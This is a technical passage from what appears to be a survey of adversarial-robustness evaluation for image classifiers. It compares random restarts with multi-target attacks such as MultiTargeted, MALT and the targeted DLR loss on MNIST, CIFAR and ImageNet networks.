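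The runs reached many separate local maxima of similar height. These were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the loss dipped along the straight line between any two of them. Mądry's group took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would not find much higher maxima than PGD does, but acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could still exist.

The contrary evidence came a year later from a defence called logit pairing. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed several versions in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Adversarial logit pairing penalises a network during training when its logits for an image differ from its logits for an attacked copy. Clean logit pairing applies the same penalty to pairs of unrelated training images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The last two take little computation because they do not require attacks during training.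 An MNIST network trained with logit squeezing kept 86.4% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack from a single random start, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own versions of these networks and attacked them much harder. They plotted the loss on two-dimensional slices around test images and found that logit pairing and squeezing could produce many local maxima. For an MNIST network with clean logit pairing, they also plotted histograms of the loss over 10,000 restarts on individual images. They marked a cross-entropy of about 2.30 on the histograms, because a ten-class network is always wrong above that value. For some images, the attack reached that level only from a good starting point.

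### Separating restarts from better settings

Mosbach's group strengthened the attack in two stages, so readers can see what each stage gained. They started from the common MNIST settings of 40 steps of 2.55 levels, with a budget of 76.5 levels. They first searched over step sizes and step counts and chose 200 steps of 50 levels. They then repeated this tuned attack from 10,000 random starts. The figures come from 1,000 test images.

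| MNIST network | Default settings, 1 run | Tuned settings, 1 run | Tuned settings, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

For the logit-squeezing network, tuning lowered the measured accuracy by 31.6 points and restarts lowered it by another 34.0. For the adversarially trained network, the reductions were 2.5 and 4.7 points. This split between tuning and restarts depends on which was applied first, and the paper does not report 10,000 restarts at the default settings. Tuning probably helped partly by letting the attack move pixels further, since the default forty steps of 2.55 levels can move a pixel by at most 102 levels, while the allowed range is up to 153 levels wide.

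Restarts gained far more points on the logit-squeezing network than on the adversarially trained one, mainly because it had far more images that could be broken. Of the images that the full attack broke, a single tuned run broke about 64% on the logit-squeezing network and 57% on the adversarially trained one, so the larger gain does not mean that adversarial examples were harder to find on the logit-squeezing network.

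On CIFAR-10, tuning the attack lowered accuracy more than adding restarts did. With a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one, the logit-squeezing network's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 7.0% with tuning and to 1.7% with 100 restarts. An adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 16.0% to 7.6% and then to 6.7%. Mosbach and colleagues also tested a network that Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% to 10.0% with tuning and to 3.6% with 100 restarts. Each of those attacks aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class.

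Restarts can also change which network looks more robust. In the MNIST table, adding logit pairing to adversarial training appears to help by 1.1 to 1.4 points when the attack makes one run. After 10,000 restarts, the network with logit pairing is 2.3 points worse. The difference is only 23 images, so it may not hold on a larger sample, but the apparent advantage has gone. Rankings are often more stable. When *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* compared rankings of 20 networks at one restart and at five, the rank correlation was above 0.97. However, five restarts would rarely expose an image with $p = 0.01$, so this is weak evidence of how thousands of restarts would affect the ranking.

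### How both findings can hold

The two experiments differ most obviously in their networks. Mądry's group studied ordinary and adversarially trained networks, while the histograms with rare successes come from a network trained with clean logit pairing, which distorts the loss around each image. Images on which only a few starts succeed should be more common with such a network.

But this cannot be the whole explanation, because restarts also broke a further 4.7% of the images on Mosbach's adversarially trained MNIST network. Mądry's experiment searched each image very thoroughly, but it covered only five images per data set. With 100,000 starts on one image, it had a 95% chance of hitting any given peak that at least 3 in 100,000 starts lead to. If restarts broke the same 4.7% of images on Mądry's network, a random sample of five would contain no such image about 79% of the time.

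Even when the final losses fall in a narrow range, some runs can find an adversarial example while others fail. Suppose the final cross-entropy for some image always lies between 0.60 and 0.70, and nearly all the probability not on the true class goes to one wrong class. The histogram would look tightly concentrated, but the classifier's answer changes at about 0.69, so only the few runs at the top of the range would find an adversarial example. Mądry's group measured how much the loss varied between runs, whereas robust accuracy depends on whether any run crosses the threshold.

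I therefore read as too strong any claim that concentrated losses make restarts unnecessary.

### Restarts on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks

Tests of CIFAR-10 networks rarely use many restarts, but Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) report an exception in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They adversarially trained a network on a small-image version of ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 57.4% under a 20-step attack and 57.2% under a 100-step attack, both without restarts. When Marius Mosbach attacked it with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, its accuracy fell to 52.9%.

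The last figure comes from a subset of 1,000 test images, and the paper does not give the accuracy after a single run on that subset. If the earlier figures cover the full test set, part of the 4.3-point drop could be chance, because the sampling error on 1,000 images is about 3 points either way. The true effect of the restarts could then be anywhere from about one to seven points, but it was probably larger than the 0.2-point effect of taking five times as many steps. Hendrycks's group noted that tests with restarts were not yet standard. Their network still scored 7.1 points higher than the adversarially trained baseline, even though the baseline had faced only a weaker attack.

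Tests with fewer restarts show much smaller gains. *MemLoss* reports the following for one of its CIFAR-10 networks under 40-step PGD:

| Restarts | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.23% |
| 5 | 51.94% |
| 10 | 51.86% |
| 20 | 51.82% |

Twenty restarts lowered the figure by 0.41 points, with the last ten accounting for only 0.04 of that. Increasing the number of steps from 40 to 1,000 without adding restarts lowered it by 0.13 points.

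With a fixed step size, a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack that fails to make a network misclassify an image often ends up looping among the same few points, and more steps are then useless. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) detected these loops and restarted the attack from a new random point, with a limit of 500 steps per image. On seven defended CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, the restarts lowered the measured accuracy by at most 0.34 points compared with stopping at the first loop.

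The gain depended on how many new starts the attack could fit in. On four of the networks, runs on unbroken images looped after 35 to 44 steps on average, which left room for roughly 11 to 14 starts. The attack gained between 0.25 and 0.34 points on these networks. On two others, runs seldom looped within 500 steps, so the attack made few jumps and gained nothing.

These small gains are compatible with the larger drop on the network by Hendrycks and colleagues. Suppose that 4% of a network's test images have $p = 0.001$. These images would be expected to lower the measured accuracy by only 0.08 points after 20 restarts, but by 2.5 points after 1,000. *MemLoss* treats its nearly flat results as a sign that the attack is close to its full strength, but they do not rule out a group of images like this. They also don't show how much further a different loss might lower the accuracy. On the paper's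 main CIFAR-10 network, five restarts of ordinary 40-step PGD reduced accuracy to 52.97%, while a 40-step attack on the margin loss reduced it to 50.89%.

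## Attacking each wrong class in turn

Restarts change where a run begins but not the loss it maximizes. If that loss leads most starts towards a class that the classifier cannot be made to predict, a tester may need many restarts. A multiple-target attack also changes the loss, so that each run pushes the image towards one particular wrong class, and it targets every class on a list in turn.

### The MultiTargeted attack

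Gowal and colleagues call their version MultiTargeted. It keeps the outer loop of an ordinary PGD attack and replaces the loss. If $\mathcal{T}$ is a list of $T$ wrong classes, run number $r$ maximises the logit difference

$$\hat{L}^{(r)}(z, y) = z_t - z_y \qquad \text{with } t = \mathcal{T}_{\,r \bmod T}$$

The subscript means that the target moves one place down the list with each run and returns to the top when the list ends. For each test image, the attack takes the next class $t$ on the list, sets the loss to $z_t - z_y$ and runs ordinary PGD from a new random start. It stops as soon as the classifier misclassifies the image, or once each class has had $R$ runs. A run with target "dog" may push the image into "frog" first, which also counts as a success, so the attack remains an untargeted test.

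To compare MultiTargeted fairly with ordinary PGD, Gowal's group gave both attacks the same number of gradient steps. On CIFAR-10, for example, 180 ordinary runs equal 20 runs against each of the nine wrong classes. The group replaced the sign step with Adam, an update rule that adjusts each pixel's step to its recent gradients. The step size started at 0.1, then fell to 0.01 halfway through the run and to 0.001 after three quarters. The group used these settings for every network because MultiTargeted seemed less sensitive to them, but tuned ordinary PGD separately for each network.

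A test against one random target is much weaker. Suppose that the classifier predicts five of the 999 wrong ImageNet classes somewhere in the region around an image. A random target is one of those five only 0.5% of the time, so an attack that must reach its target will nearly always fail. Such tests were common on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues used one to compare two adversarially trained networks, and the one with extra blocks for removing noise from its internal signals looked more robust. Gowal's group tested the two networks with MultiTargeted and found them about equally robust. The extra blocks may have reduced the number of wrong classes that an attack could reach without protecting many more images against all of them.

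### The same maximum by two routes

An image has an adversarial example if some wrong class overtakes the true class somewhere in the allowed region. A tester can look for the largest lead in either order:

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} \, \max_{t \ne y} \,(z_t - z_y) \;=\; \max_{t \ne y} \, \max_{x' \in S(x)} \,(z_t - z_y)$$

The left side is the highest value of the margin loss. The right side is the value obtained by finding the best input for each wrong class separately, then picking the best class. Both cover the same pairs of input and class, so a perfect search would give the same answer either way.

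PGD is an imperfect search, and the path it takes depends on when the wrong class is chosen. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, object that a run on the margin loss ignores classes that score lower now but could later score highest. With targeted runs, the attacker chooses between classes only after all the runs finish.

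The difference is easiest to see for a linear classifier. There, each logit difference has the same gradient $g_t$ everywhere. Leaving aside the limits of the pixel range, the highest value it can reach in the box is

$$z_t(x) - z_y(x) + \epsilon\, \|g_t\|_1$$

where $\|g_t\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This peak lies at the corner of the box where every pixel has moved by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient. Each sign step brings every pixel closer to that corner, and no pixel starts more than $2\epsilon$ away. With a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, eight steps are therefore enough from any start.

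The margin loss of the same classifier is the highest of $C-1$ such slopes, and it can have several peaks of different heights, like the two in the lopsided V of the one-dimensional example.

Suppose a run stops at a local maximum of the margin loss, where class $i$ is the leading wrong class. The margin loss equals class $i$'s logit difference at that point and is never below it at any other point, so the point is also a local maximum of class $i$'s logit difference. For a linear classifier, that local maximum is the highest value class $i$'s logit difference reaches in the whole region. If the classifier's answer is still right there, class $i$ cannot win anywhere in the region. A converged margin-loss run on a linear classifier can therefore fail only by ending at the peak of a class that cannot win.

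This explains the results of the earlier simulation with a million random linear classifiers. Gowal's group set the original input to 0, allowed changes of up to 1, and drew all weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1. They took the class with the highest logit at 0 as the true class. Ordinary PGD always succeeded when both wrong classes could get the highest logit, because every peak was then an adversarial example. It succeeded 92.39% of the time when only one could, and 96.16% of the time overall, so about half of the attackable inputs must have had only one such class.

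MultiTargeted succeeded on every attackable input. It also did so in versions of the simulation with more classes, where both attacks made $C-1$ runs.

### The theorem and its conditions

Gowal and colleagues prove that if a model with $C$ classes is linear and the allowed region is convex, MultiTargeted finds the highest possible margin within $C-1$ runs, one for each wrong class, wherever those runs start. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in the box around an image. Ordinary PGD has no such guarantee with either the margin loss or cross-entropy, because both can have several local maxima even on a linear model.

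The model needs to be linear only within the allowed region. The proof also covers models whose logit differences are strictly monotonic. It assumes that each run has enough steps of a suitable size to reach its peak, and that the list includes every wrong class. A ten-class network that met these conditions would need nine runs per input, and if all nine failed, the network would be robust at that input. A tester who knew that the network was linear could skip the attack, because the formula above gives the peak for each class directly.

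The guarantee fails when the allowed region is not convex, even if the model is linear. Suppose the input is a single number, the allowed region consists of two separate intervals, and the objective increases linearly with the input. A run that starts in the lower interval stops at that interval's upper end, because the projection returns every small step to the nearest allowed point. The run therefore never reaches the higher objective values in the other interval.

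Gowal's group built a more complex example, with three classes and a two-dimensional input, to compare the attacks. In one version, ordinary PGD on the margin loss reaches the worst input from more starting points than MultiTargeted does. Shifting the original input slightly reverses the result, so neither attack is better on all non-convex regions.

An $\ell_\infty$ test searches a box, which is convex, but the earlier layers of a deep network can bend that box into a non-convex set of values. The last layer is usually linear, so Gowal's group treats the values that reach it as the inputs of a linear classifier. If the set of those values is non-convex, the theorem no longer applies.

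MultiTargeted can lose its guarantee even when the resulting set of logits is convex, although the group argues otherwise. For example, a two-class network could take a single number as input, with a true-class logit that is always 0 and another logit that rises and falls in waves of different heights. The possible logits form an unbroken line segment, which is convex, but a run can still stop at the top of a low wave. The theorem itself still holds because it requires the network to be linear in the region.

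How useful the theorem is in practice therefore depends on how close to linear real networks are around test images. Gowal's group collected gradients suggesting that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are fairly close to linear, while the MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues is not. The group also trained two MNIST networks, and the smaller one behaved more linearly. With equal numbers of steps, MultiTargeted outperformed ordinary PGD on the smaller network but did worse on the larger one and on Mądry's.

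In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) tested the linearity of robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks. They moved each image to the edge of its allowed region in 100 steps and measured how far the gradient had changed from its value at the original image. The gradient hardly changed in random directions, but small deviations added up to a larger change in the direction of the gradient, which an attack would take.

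One of the ImageNet examples from Melamed's group was an image that AutoAttack had failed to break. Its logits followed a visibly less straight path than those of other images, and the group conjectures that networks are less linear around images that are hard to attack. If this is right, the theorem describes easy images better than hard ones, and the hard ones determine how loose the bound is. For hard images, a single run per class may stop at a local maximum of that class's logit difference, so restarts are still useful within each target.

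### Choosing targets when there are many classes

Attacking all nine wrong classes is practical on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, one 100-step run for each of the 999 wrong classes would take 99,900 steps per image, so testers attack only some of them.

The simplest rule is to take the classes with the highest logits. In the version by Gowal's group, class $t$ is on the list if fewer than $T$ wrong classes have a higher logit:

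$$\mathcal{T} = \{\, t \ne y : |\{ i \ne y : z_i > z_t \}| < T \,\}$$

On every data set, Croce and Hein target the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only 9 of 99 on CIFAR-100 and fewer than 1% on ImageNet.

A fixed list also makes the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack practical with many classes. The untargeted version must compute the gradient of every logit at each step, which takes too much time and memory on ImageNet. The targeted version uses only the boundary between the true class and one target, so the time and memory needed for each step no longer grow with the number of classes.

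Torchattacks, a public library of attacks, implements this rule. Its targeted version of Auto-PGD ranks the classes by their logits on the original image and targets the second-highest first, because the highest is the true class whenever the classifier is right. It then works down the ranking. After each run, it drops the images that are now misclassified, so later targets take less computation. The default setting is ten classes, which gives nine targets. A user who changes it to 1,000 for ImageNet gets 999 targets.

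Gao's group measured how much less effective an attack on adversarially trained networks is when it targets only the three or five most probable wrong classes instead of all of them.

| Data set | Targets | Success, relative to all targets | Time, relative to all targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | top 3 of 9 | 99.13% | 33.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | top 5 of 9 | 99.78% | 55.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | top 3 of 99 | 99.49% | 3.11% |
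| CIFAR-100 | top 5 of 99 | 99.82% | 5.07% |

If the full attack breaks half of the test images, a relative loss of 0.87% raises the measured accuracy by about 0.4 points. That difference is acceptable for a quick check during training, but it is as large as some of the gains from restarts in the previous section. Gao and colleagues also tried ranking the classes by their scores on an adversarial example instead of the original image, but this brought only limited improvement.

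### Ranking targets by distance

A high logit on the original image does not mean that a class is easy to reach. The attacker also needs to know how fast the class can catch up. For a linear classifier and an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the earlier formula for the peak gives the smallest budget at which class $t$ draws level with the true class:

$$\epsilon_t = \frac{z_y(x) - z_t(x)}{\|g_t\|_1}$$

Suppose the logit for "dog" is 2 below that of the true class and the logit for "ship" is 5 below. If the gradient norms are 50 and 200, reaching "dog" requires a perturbation budget of 0.040, while reaching "ship" requires only 0.025. With the common budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, only the attack targeting "ship" can succeed. An attack limited to one target would target "dog" if it ranked classes by logit and "ship" if it ranked them by distance.

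Melamed's group built its MALT attack on this idea. For each image, MALT takes the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and computes the gradient of each logit. It then divides the gap between each wrong class's logit and the correct class's logit by the Euclidean length of the difference between their gradients. MALT uses Auto-PGD to attack the nine classes with the smallest results.

For a linear model, the Euclidean length gives the exact distance when the budget limits the Euclidean size of the change. But the experiments used $\ell_\infty$ budgets, for which the sum of absolute values would give the exact distance. The two can produce different rankings if the gradient for one class is concentrated in a few pixels and the gradient for another is spread over many. The score is only an estimate for a deep network anyway, so the mismatch may matter little.

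The ranking adds only 100 backward passes to the 1,800 forward and backward passes of the nine runs. By the same count, AutoAttack's full set of attacks needs up to 9,727 passes per image. In timed tests, MALT was about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and about 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100.

MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke and a few more. On four CIFAR-100 networks, it lowered the measured accuracy by 0 to 0.07 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, or at most seven of 10,000 images. On five ImageNet networks, the difference was 0.02 to 0.06 points, or one to three of 5,000 images. Most of MALT's advantage is therefore speed. When Melamed's group ranked all the ImageNet classes instead of the top 100, the accuracy of the network they tested stayed at 59.84%.

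The untargeted versions of FAB and an older attack, DeepFool, use a similar estimate but choose the target again at every step, which keeps the estimate current as the gradients change. MALT ranks the classes only once, at the original image, so it can then use any targeted attack.

An attack can also pick its target early in the run. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, studied attacks that use only the model's output scores and try to lower the score of the true class. These attacks can waste many queries drifting between wrong classes. Targeting the leading wrong class early on raised the success rate by up to 27 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The switch was redundant with the margin loss, which already favours the leading wrong class. A single early choice can also fail if the chosen class cannot overtake the true class.

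### What a target list can miss

The most obvious weakness of a short target list is that it can leave out a class for which the attack would have succeeded. Melamed and colleagues show two ImageNet images that survived AutoAttack but fell to MALT when it targeted the classes with the 18th- and 52nd-highest logits, neither of which could be on a list of the top nine. The small overall gains suggest that such images are rare on the networks tested. But MALT also attacks only nine classes, so the comparison cannot show how many more images would fall to an attack on all 999 wrong classes.

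A list of target classes can also include outputs that do not count as errors. Some recent defences give the network two outputs for each real class, an ordinary one and a "dummy", so a ten-class network has 20 logits. Training steers adversarial examples of a cat into the cat's dummy output, and the finished classifier reports either output as "cat". For an image of class $y$, the dummy is output $y + 10$, and its logit will often be the largest apart from that of the ordinary output. An attack that treats every output other than $y$ as wrong may therefore mainly raise the dummy logit, which does not change the reported class.

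Adding more real classes to the list does not fully solve this. A run that maximises $z_t - z_y$ can lift class $t$ above the ordinary cat output while the dummy remains higher than both. The margin loss for such a network has to treat both outputs as correct:

$$\max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+10\}} z_i \;-\; \max(z_y,\, z_{y+10})$$

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) base an attack on this condition in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*. The attack lowers both outputs of the true class at once, giving more weight to whichever is higher. One defended CIFAR-10 network kept 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 32.01% under 100 steps of the new attack. A 1,000-step version that also targeted individual wrong classes lowered this to 29.52%, so correcting the definition of a wrong answer reduced accuracy far more than adding targets and steps did.

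### The targeted DLR loss

The plain logit difference is only one possible loss for a targeted run. Croce and Hein use a rescaled version that they call the targeted difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

$$L_{\text{DLR},t}(z, y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4}\right)}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ is the highest logit at the current point, and $z_{\pi_3}$ and $z_{\pi_4}$ are the third- and fourth-highest. The denominator is positive unless the top four logits are equal, so the loss has the same sign as the logit difference. Torchattacks adds $10^{-12}$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when those four logits are equal.

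The denominator grows in proportion to the numerator, so the loss does not depend on the scale of the logits. Making the logits very large or very small therefore does not hide the gradients from the attack. With sign steps, the plain logit difference already avoids most of this problem, because multiplying it by a positive constant does not change the sign of its gradient. Only scales extreme enough to break the arithmetic would affect it.

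Croce and Hein's untargeted DLR loss divides the margin loss by $z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}$. This denominator would not work in a targeted loss when the classifier is still right and the target has the third-highest logit. The numerator is then $z_t - z_y$ and the denominator is $z_y - z_t$, so the loss is always −1 and its gradient is zero. Replacing $z_{\pi_3}$ with the average of the third and fourth logits prevents this.

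The new denominator has its own drawback, because the loss can rise when a low-ranked target falls further behind the true class. Suppose the five highest logits are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, with the true class at 5 and the target at 1. The loss is $(1-5)/(5-2.5) = -1.6$. If the true-class logit increases to 6 and the others stay the same, the loss rises to $(1-6)/(6-2.5) \approx -1.43$.

Differentiating the loss shows that this happens whenever the target's logit is below the average of the third and fourth. On CIFAR-10, that is normally true of seven of the nine targets at the original image. A run can still succeed, because the gradient also raises the target's logit and lowers the third and fourth, but part of each step goes in the wrong direction until the target has moved up the ranking.

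This may help to explain a result by Gao's group, which compared seven ways of scaling the logit difference in a 20-step attack on a CIFAR-10 network. The plain difference broke 5,219 of the 10,000 test images and the targeted DLR loss broke 5,078. The plain difference broke all but two of the images that the DLR loss broke, plus another 143. The comparison covers only one network, which had ordinary adversarial training, so the scale of its logits is unlikely to cause trouble. The result is therefore weak evidence about networks with extreme logits, for which Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss.

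### Guided targets and single-run alternatives

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, changed the loss in a different way. Their GAMA-MT attack aims at the five leading wrong classes in turn. For target $t$, it maximises

$$p_t(x') - p_y(x') + \lambda\, \|p(x') - p(x)\|_2^2$$

where $p$ is the list of class probabilities. The last term grows as the network's output moves away from its output on the original image. It strengthens changes that are already under way and smooths the loss early in the run. The weight $\lambda$ then falls to zero, leaving only the difference between the two probabilities. Each run starts at a random corner of the box, with every pixel changed by the full budget before any clipping to the valid range.

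On ten defended CIFAR-10 networks, GAMA-MT lowered accuracy by 0.14 to 0.35 percentage points more than a plain multiple-target attack on the top five classes did. Because GAMA-MT uses probabilities, its gradient can still vanish when a network gives one class a probability close to 1, as happens with cross-entropy.

Sriramanan and colleagues point out that cycling through targets requires a lot of computation when there are many classes. The untargeted version of GAMA is meant to get a similar benefit from one run by using an extra term in the loss to find a better initial direction.

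Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, pursue the same aim with Auto-PGD. Their attack computes its initial gradient from cross-entropy, spends a few steps pushing the image away from the class that currently ranks tenth, and then continues with the untargeted DLR loss. On one CIFAR-10 network, standard untargeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss reduced accuracy to 68.23%. The new attack reduced it to 67.44% in 275 seconds, while the targeted attack took 1,938 seconds to reach 67.29%. On this network, a single, better-guided run therefore achieved most of the gain from attacking each target separately. Running both the new attack and the targeted one lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 67.25%.

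## Restarts compared with targets

A tester with a fixed amount of computing time can use it for more random starts or for more targets. Two studies, one by Gowal and colleagues and one by Croce and Hein, compared these options. In both, targets lowered the measured accuracy further on almost every network for colour images, while restarts lowered it further on most networks for MNIST digits.

### Equal numbers of steps

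Gowal's group allowed both attacks up to 180,000 steps on each CIFAR-10 image. Ordinary PGD made 180 runs of 1,000 steps, and MultiTargeted made 20 such runs against each wrong class. On MNIST the group allowed ten times as many steps. A third attack used the margin loss as a tenth objective alongside the nine logit differences and took about 11% more steps. The last column of the table counts an image as broken if any of the three attacks broke it.

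| Network | Budget | Restarts | Targets | Targets plus margin loss | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% | 44.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.07% | 53.05% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.36% | 88.18% |

The differences are small. Each test set has 10,000 images, so targets broke 46 more images than restarts on the first network and 63 more on the second, but 22 fewer on the third. The weaker attack broke almost no images that the stronger one missed. Restarts broke at most two such images on the CIFAR-10 networks, and targets broke at most three on MNIST.

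If anything, the CIFAR-10 comparison favored restarts, because the group tuned ordinary PGD for each network but left MultiTargeted at fixed settings. Extra restarts also reduced accuracy only slightly for the added computation. Ten tuned runs of 20 steps had already reduced the accuracy of the network by Mądry's group to 45.18%. Using 900 times as many steps lowered it by another 0.67 points, and dividing that same number of steps among separate targets lowered it by a further 0.46. On the TRADES network, 20 tuned runs of 50 steps left accuracy at 54.05%. Using 180 times as many steps lowered it by 0.35 points, and switching to separate targets lowered it by another 0.63.

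A second experiment varied the number of targets on four CIFAR-10 networks. MultiTargeted made 20 runs of 200 steps for each target, and ordinary PGD made the same total number of runs. With two targets, MultiTargeted was already clearly ahead on three of the networks, but not on the one by Mądry's group. Accuracy under ordinary PGD soon stopped falling as restarts increased, and a single MultiTargeted run per target did better than hundreds of ordinary restarts. Gowal and colleagues suspect that some images have very few good starting points for the ordinary attack, as in the harder one-dimensional example.

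### Five restarts against nine targets

Croce and Hein tested many more networks, with far fewer steps on each. Each run of Auto-PGD took 100 steps. The untargeted version used the DLR loss with five random starts. The targeted version used the targeted DLR loss, with one run against each of nine wrong classes.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, multiple targets lowered accuracy more than restarts did in 35 of 36 cases, with a median extra reduction of 2.5 points over all 36. In six of these cases, the limit was on the Euclidean length of the change instead of its largest entry. On MNIST, restarts did better on six of nine networks, by 0.09 to 1.41 points, and targets did better on two. On the ninth, both attacks succeeded on every image. The table shows some of these results.

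| Network | Five restarts | Nine targets | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Kim and Wang | 48.41% | 35.93% | −12.48 |
| ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues | 32.0% | 27.7% | −4.3 |
| CIFAR-100, Hendrycks and colleagues | 31.66% | 28.48% | −3.18 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 46.03% | 44.28% | −1.75 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 54.04% | 53.10% | −0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues | 31.27% | 32.34% | +1.07 |
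| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 89.75% | 90.57% | +0.82 |
| MNIST, Jang and colleagues | 92.15% | 93.56% | +1.41 |

The defence by Xiao and colleagues is the only exception outside MNIST. Its gradients are of little use to either attack, so neither figure is close to its true robust accuracy.

Seven networks lost more than 5 points of accuracy when the attack switched to targets. On five of them, accuracy was more than 20 points higher under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy than under the targeted attack, which suggests that these defences distort the gradients. For an ordinary adversarially trained network, a drop of one to three points is a better estimate of the effect of switching to targets.

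Croce and Hein also compared the untargeted and targeted versions of their Fast Adaptive Boundary attack. The targeted version did better on 29 of 32 networks outside MNIST, but the median gain was only 0.3 points, compared with 2.4 points for Auto-PGD on the same networks. The untargeted version already estimates at every step which wrong class is nearest, so specifying targets helps it less. This fits the idea that targets help mainly by correcting a poor choice of class.

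### How much the unequal budgets matter

In this second comparison, the restarts used 500 steps per image and the targets used 900. Restarts did better on MNIST despite having fewer steps, which strengthens that result. Elsewhere the difference in steps weakens the result, though probably not by much. Four more restarts would have made the step counts equal, and in the *MemLoss* tests on a CIFAR-10 network, going from five restarts to ten lowered accuracy by only 0.08 points. The extra steps might explain a good part of the smallest gaps, five of which were below 1 point, but they are unlikely to explain gaps of 2 or 3 points on similar networks.

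The TRADES network appears in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. Its accuracy was 53.10% after 900 targeted steps of Auto-PGD and 53.70% after 180,000 untargeted steps of ordinary PGD. The untargeted attack was slightly weaker despite taking 200 times as many steps. The attacks also differ in their losses and step sizes, so the lack of targets may not explain the whole gap.

The targeted and untargeted DLR losses also have different denominators, so Croce and Hein changed more than the choice of class. The untargeted DLR loss was not especially weak. Over 43 networks, untargeted Auto-PGD left an average accuracy of 48.53% with the DLR loss and 49.46% with the margin loss. But Doldo and colleagues found that Auto-PGD, with 500 iterations and five restarts, was often weaker than PGD with a fixed step size, so a better untargeted attack might have narrowed some of the gaps.

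### Smooth and rugged networks

Gowal's group explains the difference between MNIST and the other data sets by how close each network is to linear inside the allowed region. On a linear network, one run per wrong class is enough. On a network that is far from linear, even a run aimed at the right class needs a good starting point, and a multiple-target attack is at a disadvantage because it divides its starting points among all the classes.

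A small calculation shows where the balance lies. Suppose that only one of nine wrong classes can win. Let $b$ be the chance that an ordinary run succeeds and $a$ the chance that a run aimed at the right class succeeds, and assume that runs aimed at the other eight classes always fail. Nine ordinary runs cost as much as one run against each class, so the two methods are equally good when

$$a = 1 - (1-b)^9$$

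For small $b$, this is roughly $9b$. If $b$ is 13%, targets do better once $a$ exceeds about 71%, and on a linear network $a$ is 100%. On a rugged network, $b$ might be 1% and $a$ 2%. Aiming at the right class then doubles a run's chance of success, but only one run in nine aims at it. After 180 runs, the chance of success is 84% with restarts and 33% with targets.

To measure how linear real networks are, Gowal and colleagues stacked each logit's gradients at a hundred random points as the rows of a matrix. They computed the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the rows extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. If a two-pixel network has the gradient (3, 4) at all hundred points, the singular values are 50 and 0. If half the points have (3, 4) and the other half (4, −3), both values are about 35. They divided the singular values by the largest one, so a steep fall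 after the first value indicates that the gradients mostly share one direction.

The values fell more steeply for the three CIFAR-10 networks than for two of the three MNIST networks. The third, a smaller one, allows a comparison within a single data set:

| MNIST network | 180 ordinary runs | 20 runs per target | 180 runs per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
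| Gowal and colleagues, larger | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Gowal and colleagues, smaller | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

The first two columns use equal numbers of steps, and the third uses nine times as many. On the two rugged networks, 180 runs against each class and 180 ordinary runs gave results within seven images of each other. Targeting the right class therefore made little difference there, and success depended on having enough starts. On the smaller, smoother network, 20 runs per target did better than 180 ordinary runs.

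Three networks are a small sample, but this table is better evidence for the explanation than the contrast between data sets. MNIST tests usually allow a change of 0.3, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget, and any network can curve more over a larger region. The three MNIST networks all had the same budget. The smaller one is also much less robust, so more wrong classes can probably outscore the right one. That made targets less useful in the simulations with linear classifiers, but targets still brought the largest gain on this network.

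In the singular-value test, Gowal's group treats a network as linear if only one singular value is above zero, but this shows only that the gradients are parallel. A logit that rises and falls along one direction can also have parallel gradients, and a run can get stuck at one of its local optima. The test also samples random points, but Melamed's group found larger departures from linearity along the gradient, which an attack follows.

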